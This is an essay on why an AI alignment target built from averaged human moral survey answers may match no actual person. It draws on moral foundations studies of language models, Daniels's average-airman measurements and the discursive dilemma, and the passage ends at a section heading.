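# Why an AI Aligned to the Average Human's Morality May Match No Human

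## How survey averages become a target for AI

An alignment target is the standard of values or behaviour that developers train an AI system towards, or that researchers score it against. One way to set a target for moral questions is to give a questionnaire to a large sample of people, average their answers, and treat the result as the human position. The closer an AI system's answers are to that average, the better aligned it is considered to be. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to decide first which moral theory is correct. But the method rests on the assumption that an average of many people's moral views is itself a moral view that somebody holds, or at least could hold, and this is open to doubt.

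In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave a standard moral questionnaire to fifteen large language models, the systems behind chatbots. On a scale from 0 to 5, the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 differ from those of the average politically moderate American by about 1.1 points, and those from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick differ by about a third of a point. By this measure, Llama 4 Maverick is better aligned. Whether that is a good thing depends on what the average is and how researchers calculate it.

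### The questionnaire and the average profile

The questionnaire in this case is the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), by the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek. It is based on moral foundations theory, the view that moral judgments draw on several distinct kinds of intuition, called "foundations". The original five are care (about suffering and cruelty), fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and tradition, and purity, which covers disgust, chastity and the unnatural.

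Respondents first rate how relevant various considerations are to their sense of right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). They then rate their agreement with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", also from 0 to 5. Thirty of the 32 items count towards the scores, six for each foundation, and the other two check whether respondents are paying attention. A foundation score is either the sum of its six ratings, from 0 to 30, or their mean. Someone who answers the care items with 5, 4, 5, 4, 3 and 2 has a sum of 23 and a mean of 3.83.

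The five scores together make up a person's moral profile. To get the average profile of *n* people, researchers take each foundation *f* separately and average the individual scores *F*:

$$\bar{F}_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_{i,f}$$

The calculation averages each kind of score separately, so the outcome is the same whether or not the people with high care scores also have low purity scores.

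The scoring sheet gives such a profile for politically moderate Americans: 20.2, 20.5, 16.0, 16.5 and 12.6 out of 30. Dividing these scores by six puts them on the same scale as the model profiles that Costa and colleagues published. The last column below is the mean of the five gaps, ignoring their sign.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
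| Moderate Americans | 3.37 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.10 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.17 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 2.07 | 0.35 |

According to the same sheet, American liberals generally score a bit higher than moderates on care and fairness and much lower on the other three foundations. GPT-4.1 differs from the moderate average in the same directions, so the ranking of the two models might well reverse if liberals were the reference group.

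Psychologists have since revised the instrument. The five-foundation structure fitted the data poorly in many samples, especially outside Western countries, and critics objected that a single fairness score combined two ideas of justice. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues replaced fairness with equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit or contribution). Their MFQ-2 has 36 new statements, six for each of six foundations. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5, and each foundation's score is the mean of its six ratings. In samples from 19 nations, the correlation between equality and proportionality averaged only 0.21, so the old fairness score averaged two concerns that vary largely independently.

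### From respondents to a score

Someone has to choose whose answers to average before a survey average can become a target for AI. In the MFQ-2 data, the mean loyalty score is 2.66 in Japan and 4.42 in Egypt on a scale from 1 to 5, so a model cannot be close to both. Averaging across countries still requires deciding how much weight each one gets. Atari and colleagues recruited about 205 people in each nation, so a plain average over all their respondents would give New Zealand as much weight as Nigeria, which has a far larger population.

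The target also depends on which questions a survey asks. Some versions of the theory include a sixth foundation, liberty, which concerns coercion and domination. Neither questionnaire has a liberty score, so a target built from either one would not reveal whether a model was indifferent to coercion.

Researchers can use a survey average in a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, by measuring how far each model's answers are from the human mean. A developer could also train a model to reduce that distance by rewarding answers closer to the mean. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) used the MFQ-2 as a benchmark. Four models answered it a hundred times in each of eight languages, and Aksoy compared their scores with those of human respondents in six of the languages. The paper treated closeness to human scores as alignment. For example, GPT-4o-mini's loyalty and authority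 ratings did not differ significantly from the human ones, but its care ratings did.

### A benchmark built on average human ratings

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used short scenes instead of general statements. In each of 116 scenes, someone breaks one kind of moral rule. For example, a student copies a classmate's answers on a makeup exam (fairness), or an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year (loyalty). Other scenes show people who are merely odd, such as someone who refuses to replace an old rotary phone. Human respondents had already rated the scenes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Kirgis asked 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to rate them, one at a time. For most models, the rating is the mean of ten separate answers. Where the provider disclosed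 answer probabilities, Kirgis instead averaged the three most probable answers, weighted by their probabilities.

The main measure is a difference of averages. For a foundation *f* and a provider *p*,

$$\Delta_{f,p} = \frac{1}{|Q_{f,p}|}\sum_{q \in Q_{f,p}} \left(s_{q,p} - \bar{h}_q\right)$$

where *Q* is the set of questions for that foundation, *s* is the rating from the provider's models and *h̄* is the average human rating of the same scene. A positive result means that the models judge such violations more harshly than people do on average, a negative one that they judge them more leniently. Because the differences keep their signs, they can cancel: a model that is one point too harsh on one scene and one point too lenient on the next gets a perfect zero.

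The models ranked the moral foundations roughly as people did. The largest gap was on loyalty, where models were more lenient than the human mean, especially OpenAI's. They were also more lenient on authority and purity (labelled "sanctity" in the vignettes), and harsher on care, fairness and liberty. Most models gave behaviour that was merely odd a score of about zero, but those from Meta and xAI rated it at least as severely as people did.

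Kirgis then reduced the ratings to the two dimensions along which the models differed most and plotted the human average on the same axes. Models clustered by provider. For almost every provider, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller and earlier ones, giving less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. All of these models are now old, so the pattern is evidence about that generation, not about current systems.

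Kirgis acknowledges that the study cannot identify the cause. One possible cause is fine-tuning after the main training. Another, for loyalty in particular, is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. Kirgis also describes the human sample as nationally representative, but the psychologists who collected the ratings had recruited only people aged 18 to 40, from an online panel, in equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. The benchmark uses that group's mean as its zero point.

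Distance from zero in the formula is an error only if a model ought to match the human mean. Kirgis is undecided about that, calling the drift "(possibly) concerning" and asking whether a perfect match with a human baseline should be the goal.

A questionnaire written for people may also measure something different in a model. When Costa and colleagues told models to play a character, one character raised the average purity score from 1.95 to 4.40 and another lowered it to 1.02. A model's answers may depend heavily on the role in the prompt, whereas a person's are supposed to reflect a fairly settled outlook. Aksoy instructed the models never to use words such as "cannot" or "unable", which makes it hard to tell whether an answer is the model's view or a forced choice. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a review of moral evaluations, cites an experiment in which models were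 consistent within the questionnaire and within the vignettes, but the values they endorsed in the questionnaire conflicted with their judgments in the vignettes. A small distance from the human mean is therefore weak evidence that a model will act as people would.

### Mean, median, majority and distribution

The human rating in Kirgis's formula is a single number for each scene, and very different groups of people can produce the same number. Suppose nine people rate the scene in which a girl ignores her father's orders by taking the car after her curfew. Their ratings are

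0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4.

The *mean* is the sum of the ratings divided by the number of people, which is 20/9, or about 2.2. All the studies above use "average" in this sense. The *median* is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted, here 3. A *majority* is more than half of the people. No single rating has a majority, since the most common one, 4, comes from only four people, but five of the nine rated the act at least very wrong (3 or 4). The *distribution* is how often each answer occurs: three people at 0, one at 1, nobody at 2, one at 3 and four at 4.

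A model that answers 2, "somewhat wrong", is 0.2 from the mean and does very well on the benchmark, even though 2 is the only answer that none of the nine people chose. A model that answers 4 gives the largest group's answer but is 1.8 from the mean. If all nine people had answered 2, the mean would have been nearly the same, and so would each model's score.

The mean can still be useful as a compromise. It has the smallest total squared distance from everyone's ratings, so it is a natural choice for anyone who wants to avoid being very far from anybody, but that doesn't justify describing it as what people think.

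### How far developers have adopted the target

None of these studies identifies a developer that says it aims for the average person's morality. Anthropic, for example, has trained models to criticise and revise their own answers using a written list of principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. The average mostly enters AI development in less explicit ways.

Benchmarks are the clearest way that survey averages become a target. Kierans and colleagues found that most existing moral evaluations test whether a model's outputs match human values, and that far fewer test whether it can apply a moral principle correctly. They define matching as predicting the whole distribution of judgments in a population, which is harder than predicting the mean. But if a developer adjusts a model until it does well on a benchmark that uses the mean, the mean has become a training goal, whether or not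 anyone chose it.

Labelled data can have a similar effect. Several annotators may judge whether the same example is acceptable, and if the dataset keeps only the majority's label, the model never trains on the minority's answers. Preference training also merges many judgments into one, because people choose between pairs of responses and developers fit a single score to all their choices. Kirgis describes the result as rewards that narrowly mirror human preferences. So the objections to averaging apply most directly to how researchers measure models. They apply to training to the extent that labels and preference data behave like averages, which requires a separate argument.

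### Unrepresentative or incoherent

Critics of an averaged target can mean two things, and the evidence for one is no evidence for the other.

One objection is that the target is unrepresentative, meaning that few actual people hold that set of moral views or come close to holding it. The rating of 2 is unrepresentative of the nine respondents in this sense. An average profile could be unrepresentative of a whole population if few people came close to the mean on all five or six foundations at once. Checking this requires data on individuals, because the average profile doesn't show how many people are near it.

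The other charge is that the target is incoherent. A set of views is coherent if it contains no contradictions. A target that includes "All lying is wrong", "What she told him was a lie" and "What she told him was not wrong" is incoherent, and this can be seen without a survey. People do contradict themselves, so an incoherent set of views might even be popular, but nobody could hold it consistently.

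A rating of 2 for the girl with the car is coherent, although none of the nine gave it. So is a profile with 3.4 on care and 2.1 on purity, since such scores don't contradict each other. Yes-or-no judgments can contradict each other when they are logically connected. A defender can say that an unrepresentative target may still be a reasonable compromise among people who disagree, and a model could follow it. But a model that acts on any two of the three statements about lying has to violate the third.

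## Why few people are close to the average on every dimension

The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874) made the average person an object of study, including moral qualities from the start. Astronomers who measured the same star many times got slightly different results, and they took the mean as the most probable true value. *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences* (Jahoda, 2015) describes how Quetelet applied this reasoning to human populations. He thought that people differ because of many "accidental causes", which cancel out in a large enough sample, leaving *l'homme moyen*, the average man. Quetelet at first regarded the average man as a fiction, but later saw him as a genuine type and as the most moral, most intelligent and most beautiful of men. *Adolphe Quetelet, Social Physics and the Average Men of Science* (Donnelly, 2016) quotes Quetelet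 as writing that whatever deviated from a perfectly determined average man would constitute "deformity and disease".

The analogy with astronomy is weak. A star has one position, so a measurement that differs from it is an error, but nine people who disagree about a girl taking her father's car are not measuring a single quantity. Someone who believes in moral facts could reply that opinions are imperfect estimates of those facts, and that averaging improves the estimate. But averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions, so it doesn't remove a prejudice that a whole population shares. The mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot worried that separately averaged measurements might not fit together into a possible body. Even if they do, there may be hardly anyone with that body.

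### Daniels's search for the average airman

In 1950 the US Air Force took detailed body measurements of its flying personnel. In *The "Average Man"?*, Gilbert Daniels (1952), a lieutenant at the Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory, checked how many of 4,063 of these men were average, using ten measurements that are useful for designing clothes. He counted men as average on a measurement if they were within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. (The standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the mean.) For height, this meant 173.95 to 177.95 cm, after rounding to suit the tabulated data.

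This is a generous definition. It covered between 24% and 31% of the men on most measurements, and 42% on neck circumference, where rounding widened the band a lot. Daniels then applied the ten criteria one after another, keeping only the men who had met all of them so far. The last column below shows how many would have remained if the measurements had been unrelated.

| Measurement | Average on this one | Average on all so far | Expected if unrelated |
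|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

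The expected numbers come from multiplying the separate shares. About 26% of the men were of average height and 25% had an average chest, so if the two were unrelated, about 6.5% would be average on both. Multiplying all ten shares gives about 0.0000028, or 0.01 men out of 4,063. At that rate, the Air Force would have had to measure about 350,000 men to expect one who was average on all ten dimensions.

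Body measurements are correlated, so tall men tend to have long arms and legs. Among the 302 men of average height and chest, 47% also had an average sleeve length, compared with 31% of the whole sample. Because of such correlations, twelve men remained after six steps, rather than the one or two expected if the measurements were independent. Still, no one remained after the last step. Changing the order of the steps would change the intermediate counts but not this result.

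Daniels also looked at 100 measurements of one of the two men who had lasted nine steps. The man was in the middle 40% of the population on 62 of them, below that range on 29, and above it on 9.

The count of zero depended partly on luck and partly on how "average" was defined. Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the procedure on two modern databases, with a slightly wider band of 0.35 standard deviations. Three of 6,068 US military personnel, or about one in 2,000, were average on all ten measurements. Of 2,391 North American and European civilians, one was average on the first nine measurements and nobody was average on all ten. Both databases included women, but the three people who were average on every measurement were all men. An even wider band would have included more people.

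### The same test on moral scores

With five moral foundations instead of ten body measurements, fewer people should be eliminated. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) provides the figures needed to estimate how many. The figures come from 1,282 Norwegians' answers to a translation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Ratings in this version run from 1 to 6, so each foundation's score can range from 6 to 36.

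| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 26.7 | 4.2 |
| Fairness | 27.0 | 3.8 |
| Loyalty | 21.6 | 4.6 |
| Authority | 22.0 | 4.5 |
| Purity | 20.0 | 5.0 |

Care and fairness correlate at 0.61, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means one score determines the other. Loyalty, authority and purity correlate with each other at 0.64 to 0.67. Care and fairness correlate more weakly with those three, at 0.08 to 0.37.

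These figures don't reveal how many individuals are near the mean on everything, but they allow an estimate if the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to five dimensions. For a small tolerance of *ε* standard deviations either way, the share of people inside it on all five foundations is approximately

$$P \approx \frac{(2\varepsilon)^5}{(2\pi)^{5/2}\sqrt{\det R}}$$

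where *R* is the table of correlations and det *R*, its determinant, is about 0.14. The numerator is the volume of the region that counts as average, and the rest is how densely people are packed at the centre. With Daniels's tolerance of 0.3 this gives 2.7 people. That is slightly too high, because the density falls off away from the centre, and allowing for this brings it down to about 2.3. So only two or three of the 1,282 Norwegians would count as average on all five foundations.

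The answer depends heavily on the tolerance:

| Tolerance (standard deviations) | Average on one foundation | Average on all five, if unrelated | Average on all five, with the actual correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 302 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 491 | 11 | 23 |
| 1.0 | 875 | 190 | 290 |

With a tolerance of one standard deviation, nearly a quarter of the sample counts as average on every dimension. But this tolerance includes any purity score from 15 to 25, and people at opposite ends of that range disagree substantially about purity. A tolerance of 0.3 standard deviations is only 1.1 to 1.5 points, which is strict for whole-number scores, so the count of two or three is rough. A reasonable tolerance is probably somewhere in between, and at 0.5 about 2% of people have roughly the average profile.

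Whether 2% makes the average profile unrepresentative depends on the comparison. Under a normal distribution, no other profile has more people within the same distance of it. People are most densely concentrated around the average, but in five dimensions the space near any one point is very small compared with the space further out. The objection that hardly anyone holds the average profile therefore applies to every other precise profile too. The objection to the average is stronger when the distribution has a different shape, or when people describe the average as typical.

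### Distance from the mean as a measure of human likeness

Andersen and Dichas wanted to know how close six small language models were to the Norwegians, and whether they could move them closer. Their measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance, a distance that takes account of how people vary:

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Here *x* is a model's moral profile, *μ* is the average human profile, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which describes how much people vary on each foundation and how much the foundations vary together. With a single foundation, *d*² is the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean, so a score two standard deviations away has a *d*² of 4.

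When *d*² covers several foundations, unusual combinations of scores make it larger. Loyalty and authority are correlated at 0.67, so Norwegians who score high on one usually score high on the other. If these were the only two foundations, someone one standard deviation above the mean on both would have a *d*² of 1.2, while someone one standard deviation above on loyalty and one below on authority would have a *d*² of 6.1.

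Andersen and Dichas interpret a lower *d*² as more human-like. The trouble is that most humans don't have a low *d*² either. Averaged over the *n* people who supplied the mean and the covariances, it is exactly equal to the number of dimensions:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x_i-\mu) = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = 5$$

The average *d*² is 5 because *Σ* is the average of the products (*x*ᵢ − *μ*)(*x*ᵢ − *μ*)ᵀ. Multiplying *Σ* by its inverse gives a matrix with five ones on the diagonal, which add up to 5. This holds whether or not the population's scores follow a bell curve. A model with a *d*² of 2 is therefore much closer to the Norwegian mean than Norwegians are on average.

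To change the models' answers, Andersen and Dichas added a short persona to the prompt, describing the model as an adult Norwegian who had grown up in a Nordic welfare society and had a moderate moral outlook, typical of the population. The table shows the results for the three models that had answered the questionnaire attentively. Each percentage is the share of respondents who would be closer to the mean than the model, assuming a normal distribution.

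| | *d*² without persona | Respondents closer | *d*² with persona | Respondents closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.65 | 40% | 2.05 | 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.26 | 72% | 2.37 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | 96% | 2.69 | 25% |

The persona asked for a moderate and typical outlook. It made Qwen3-8B, which started out as an outlier, much less unusual. Gemma 4 was already closer to the mean than most Norwegians without the persona. With it, Gemma 4 gave the outlook requested, and only 16% of Norwegians were closer to the mean. Andersen and Dichas correctly count this as a 44% reduction in distance, but it did not make Gemma 4 more like a randomly chosen Norwegian.

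A model can also get a low *d*² by giving flat or middling answers regardless of an item's content. Three of the six models did this and failed the questionnaire's attention check, which consists of one item that attentive people rate low and another that they rate high. These models' profiles were still close to the human mean on every foundation, and Andersen and Dichas warn against taking this for human likeness.

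Someone who ticked 4 for every item without reading any of them would score 24 on each foundation. The published means and correlations give that profile a *d*² of about 2.0, the same as Gemma 4 with its persona, and closer to the mean than roughly five in six actual respondents.

Andersen and Dichas also tried to steer the models by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity. One version was supposed to push Gemma 4 away from loyalty and towards betrayal. The model's loyalty score hardly moved, but its five scores became more alike, and its *d*² fell from 5.42 to 1.87. By this measure, the change was one of the most successful ways of making the model resemble Norwegians.

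The attention check catches the worst of these cases, and Andersen and Dichas were right to exclude the models that failed it. But passing the check doesn't show that a model has the right combination of views. Andersen and Dichas asked each question in a new conversation, so their data contain no correlations between a model's answers.

If the Norwegian scores are normally distributed, Norwegians differ from their national mean by an average of about 0.6 points per item on each foundation. Costa and colleagues' data imply that the mean gap between a model and the average politically moderate American is 0.35 for Llama 4 Maverick and 1.11 for GPT-4.1. If moderate Americans vary about as much as Norwegians, Llama 4 Maverick is closer to their average than most of them are, and GPT-4.1 is further away than most. A model that met a target of zero would be closer to the average than almost anyone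 in the group it is supposed to resemble.

### Clusters and cancelling views

The estimates that rely on a normal distribution assume that opinion has a single peak in the middle. If it has two peaks, fewer people are near the mean, possibly none. For example, if half of a population has one score and half has another, everyone is exactly one standard deviation from the mean. The average *d*² is 1, as it always is in one dimension, but here nobody has a lower value.

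Moral profiles may fall into groups to some extent. Haidt, Graham and Joseph argued in 2009 that the usual left-right spectrum hides distinct moral types. They sorted respondents to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire into four clusters. Secular liberals scored high on care and fairness and low on the other three foundations, while social conservatives gave those three much more weight. Libertarians scored comparatively low on all five foundations, and the religious left comparatively high. Averaging the four groups gives a middling profile that is typical of none of them.

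Finding four groups doesn't prove that the middle is empty, because a clustering procedure will divide any population into four groups if set to find four, even a population with a single peak and no gaps. To show that the average falls into a gap, researchers would have to compare the number of people near it with the number a single bell curve predicts. The Norwegian correlations can't show whether there is a gap, because populations of very different shapes can have the same correlations.

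People can also end up in the middle without holding moderate views. The best evidence comes from American politics, where Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, asked people to choose among seven concrete policies on each of twelve issues, including abortion, taxes and gun control. Option 4 was the moderate one, options 3 and 5 were the usual positions of the two parties, and options 1, 2, 6 and 7 were more extreme than the positions of nearly all politicians. On the typical issue, about 45% of people chose one of the extreme options and only 18% chose the moderate one. Yet when Broockman averaged each person's answers over all twelve issues, most people came out close to 4, because their strong views in opposite directions cancelled out.

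The strong answers could have been careless, so Broockman asked 515 people the same questions again two months later. Answers to the same question correlated at 0.56 between the two surveys, while answers to different questions correlated at only 0.13. This suggests that people had fairly stable views on each issue, and that their general ideology did not predict those views. *The Delegate Paradox*, by Ahler and Broockman, shows the same pattern in five voters from one Californian district. Each took the liberal side on three or four of five bills, and a standard ideological scale placed all five just left of centre, but no two had the same combination of positions.

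Political scientists disagree about how common this is. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Moderates*, concluded that most people who give a mix of liberal and conservative answers are genuine centrists. Their statistical model sorts respondents into people whose views fit somewhere on a line from liberal to conservative, people who share one other pattern of views, and people who answer at random. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also called *Moderates*, object that the line can fit many more patterns of answers than the one other pattern can. Someone who is liberal on social issues and conservative on economic ones may fit the line badly but still fit it better than the alternatives, so the model counts this person as a centrist. This happened often in their simulations. The objection seems right to the extent that Fowler and colleagues relied on yes-or-no questions, which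 can't show directly whether anyone prefers a moderate policy. Broockman's questions can, because they offer seven options, but they are a single set of questions about policy, so the 45% should not be applied to moral views.

High and low answers can also cancel out within a single moral foundation score. On a scale from 0 to 5, someone who answers 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 has the same mean of 2.5 as someone who answers 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3. In the Norwegian data, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistent the answers to a foundation's six items are, is between 0.62 and 0.72, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.3 between items. So even the few people who are near the mean on all five foundations may disagree about particular questions.

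### The mean as a compromise

A defender of averaging can accept all of this and say that nobody needs to live at the average for it to be a good target. A fire station between two villages can serve both of them, even if no one lives at the site. The mathematical version of this defence is that the mean has the smallest total squared distance from everyone, which follows from an identity that holds for any target *t*:

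$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-t\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}\rVert^2 + n\,\lVert t-\bar{x}\rVert^2$$

The left side is the total squared distance from everyone's profile to the target. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the target, and the second is zero only if the target is the mean. The identity also holds for squared Mahalanobis distance and for a population with two peaks and an empty middle.

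The Norwegian respondents' average squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean profile is 5. If a developer instead used the profile of a randomly chosen respondent, the expected average squared distance would be 10. Because the mean is substantially closer to respondents on average, the lack of people near it is by itself a weak objection to using it.

How good the defence is depends on whether squared distance measures what matters. Take again the nine people who rated the girl with the car 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4:

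| Target | Total squared distance | Total distance | People who gave this rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 35 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 58 | 16 | 4 |

A rating of 2, the whole number nearest the mean, is best by squared distance. If a gap of four points is four times as bad as a gap of one point, rather than sixteen times, 3 is slightly better. If only the number of people who agree with the target matters, 4 is clearly best.

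Squaring the distance makes some sense, because people can probably put up with an AI system that is a bit stricter or more relaxed than they are, and mind much more if it treats something they consider a grave wrong as trivial. But squared distance also counts errors in both directions as equally bad, and often they aren't. Daniels gives the example of a doorway. If it is only as high as the average man, everyone taller has to stoop, whereas a doorway for a man of 6 feet 1 inch is high enough for 95% of the airmen. Extra headroom does no harm, so the mean is a poor choice. Similarly, an AI system that is too relaxed about cruelty may do more damage than one that is too strict about it.

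People at both ends also have to be able to accept the middle position. If half of the users want an AI system to help with something and the other half want it to refuse, giving half of the help may satisfy neither group. On a rating scale, the midpoint still counts as a partial success for everyone.

### Using the person nearest the centre

If nobody holds the average profile, a simple fix is to replace it with the profile of the respondent closest to it. At least one person then holds the target. By the identity above, this person also has the smallest total squared distance to the other respondents.

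With five foundation scores, replacing the average with the nearest real person's profile would barely increase people's distance from the target. Under a normal distribution, the nearest of 1,282 people would have a *d*² of about 0.2, so the average squared distance would rise from 5 to 5.2, or by 4%. But the replacement would also help very little, because the new target would have almost the same five scores as the old one and about as many people near it. Only one person is certain to hold it, which is far short of a substantial number.

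In a divided population, the person closest to the average may be unusual. Among the nine people who rated the girl with the car, the one closest to the mean of 2.2 is the only one who answered 3. If there are two large moral camps, the rule will tend to pick someone in neither camp, or a member of one whose views are close to the other's. It could also pick a careless respondent, since flat answers tend to end up near the centre. Andersen and Dichas's attention check would have excluded about 8% of the Norwegians, even after an earlier screening had removed 35 people.

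The choice is also unstable, because several people may be almost equally close to the mean, and adding a few respondents or changing the weights can make a different one the nearest. Their five scores would be nearly the same, but they could differ greatly in their answers to the thirty questions and in their views on everything the questionnaire leaves out.

A developer could look for the person closest to the average on all thirty questions at once. This would specify more of the target's views, but even the closest person would be far from the average. With thirty dimensions, the average *d*² is 30, and under a normal approximation the nearest of 1,282 people would have a *d*² of about 11. That person's distance from the mean, *d*, would be about 60% of a typical respondent's, compared with about 20% when there are only five scores to match.

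## Taking the majority answer to each question

Many moral questions have yes-or-no answers, with no scale to average over. A chatbot asked to help with a lie, for example, either helps or refuses. For such questions, the counterpart of the average profile is the issue-by-issue majority, the set of positions formed by taking the majority answer to each question separately. Researchers create one whenever they label each example in a moral dataset with the answer that most annotators gave. Each label then has majority support, but nobody may agree with all of them, and the labels can even contradict each other.

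### A winning combination that nobody chose

Suppose that three people vote for a president, a senator and a representative, choosing a Democrat (D) or a Republican (R) each time.

| | President | Senator | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | D | D | R |
| Voter 2 | D | R | D |
| Voter 3 | R | D | D |
| Majority | D | D | D |

If three voters fill three offices with the ballots DDR, DRD and RDD, Democrats win every office by two votes to one, although nobody voted for three Democrats. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) call it a paradox when the winning combination gets the fewest votes, or ties for the fewest. Another of their examples has four offices and eleven voters. DDDR, DDRD, DRDD and RDDD get two votes each, and RRRR gets three. Democrats win each office by six votes to five, but the most common ballot is the exact opposite of the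 result.

The same can happen with moral questions. In a dataset, the majority label for eating meat, gambling and missing a friend's funeral could be "wrong" in each case, even if every annotator thought one of the three was fine.

This takes at least three questions. With two, the majorities must share at least one person, because together they add up to more than the whole group. More generally, if a share *s* of people agrees with the majority on each of *k* questions, each question rules out at most a share of 1 − *s*, so

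$$\text{share agreeing with the majority on all } k \text{ questions} \;\geq\; 1 - k(1-s)$$

If a share *s* of people gives the majority answer to each of *k* questions, somebody is guaranteed to hold all *k* majority answers only if *s* is greater than (*k* − 1)/*k*. Each majority has to be larger than two thirds for three questions, and larger than about 96.4% for 28.

Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990, on subjects ranging from child care to term limits. Brams and colleagues analysed the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County, where 11 of the propositions won a majority. None of these voters was on the winning side of all 28.

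It is not very surprising that no ballot matched the full result. As Brams and colleagues point out, 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations, so more than 99% of them had to receive no votes. Between 7% and 16% of voters skipped any given proposition, and anyone who skipped one could not match the full result. Even the most common ballots were rare, with 1.75% of voters leaving all 28 propositions blank and 1.72% voting no on all of them. As with average profiles, hardly anyone holds a particular combination of views if it is specific enough.

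Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are better evidence. Three questions allow only eight combinations, so an even split would have given each combination 12.5% of the voters. The result was yes, no, yes, which fewer than 6% of voters had chosen, making it the fifth most common combination. About half of the voters were simply for or against the bonds, with 26% voting yes on all three and 25% voting no on all three.

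Such mixtures arise when the majorities on different questions are made up of different people. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and NAFTA, a trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. Only 18% of members voted for both, while 36% supported only NAFTA and 32% only the budget. No Republicans voted for the budget, while 75% of Republicans and only 40% of Democrats voted for NAFTA.

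People don't necessarily dislike a combination that few of them chose first. Brams and colleagues show that the issue-by-issue majority is the combination that agrees with the most individual votes, counted over all voters and questions. In the example with three voters, DDD agrees with six of the nine votes, while each voter's own ballot agrees with only five. This result is the yes-or-no version of the argument that the mean is closest to everyone.

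The argument works if people judge each question on its own, but the value of one answer sometimes depends on the others. A voter may want the state to issue all three bonds or none, because each project is useless without the others. Issuing two of the three is the worst result for this voter, although it counts as two agreements. Brams and colleagues suggest letting people vote on whole combinations, by approving as many as they like or by ranking them, but they say this becomes burdensome with more than about eight combinations. Choosing the most common combination would also have had a drawback for the bonds, because yes to everything would have won by only one percentage point over no to everything.

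### Majority answers that contradict each other

Nobody chose DDD, although anyone could have. But when questions are logically connected, the majority answers can form a set that nobody could hold consistently.

Suppose that a woman's friend is hiding from her former husband. He comes to the door, and the woman falsely tells him that she doesn't know where her friend is. A survey asks people whether they accept three propositions:

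- *p*: This lie prevents serious harm.
- *q*: A lie that prevents serious harm is permissible.
- *r*: This lie is permissible.

Suppose also that everyone thinks nothing except preventing serious harm could justify this lie. They therefore accept *r* exactly when they accept both *p* and *q*. The respondents fall into three blocs of equal size:

| | *p* | *q* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | yes | yes | yes |
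| Bloc 2 | yes | no | no |
| Bloc 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Bloc 1 thinks the man is dangerous and that lying to prevent serious harm is permissible. Bloc 2 agrees that he is dangerous but objects to lying even then. Bloc 3 accepts such lies but thinks the man is harmless. Each bloc's views are consistent, but the majority views are not. Most people believe that this lie prevents serious harm, that lies that prevent serious harm are permissible, and that this lie is not permissible. When consistent individuals produce an inconsistent issue-by-issue majority like this, it is called a discursive dilemma.

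No model can follow all three majority answers, so describing the result as a compromise doesn't help. The contradiction depends on making people answer yes or no. If they give suitably graded answers instead, the averages can stay coherent.

### From courts to other groups

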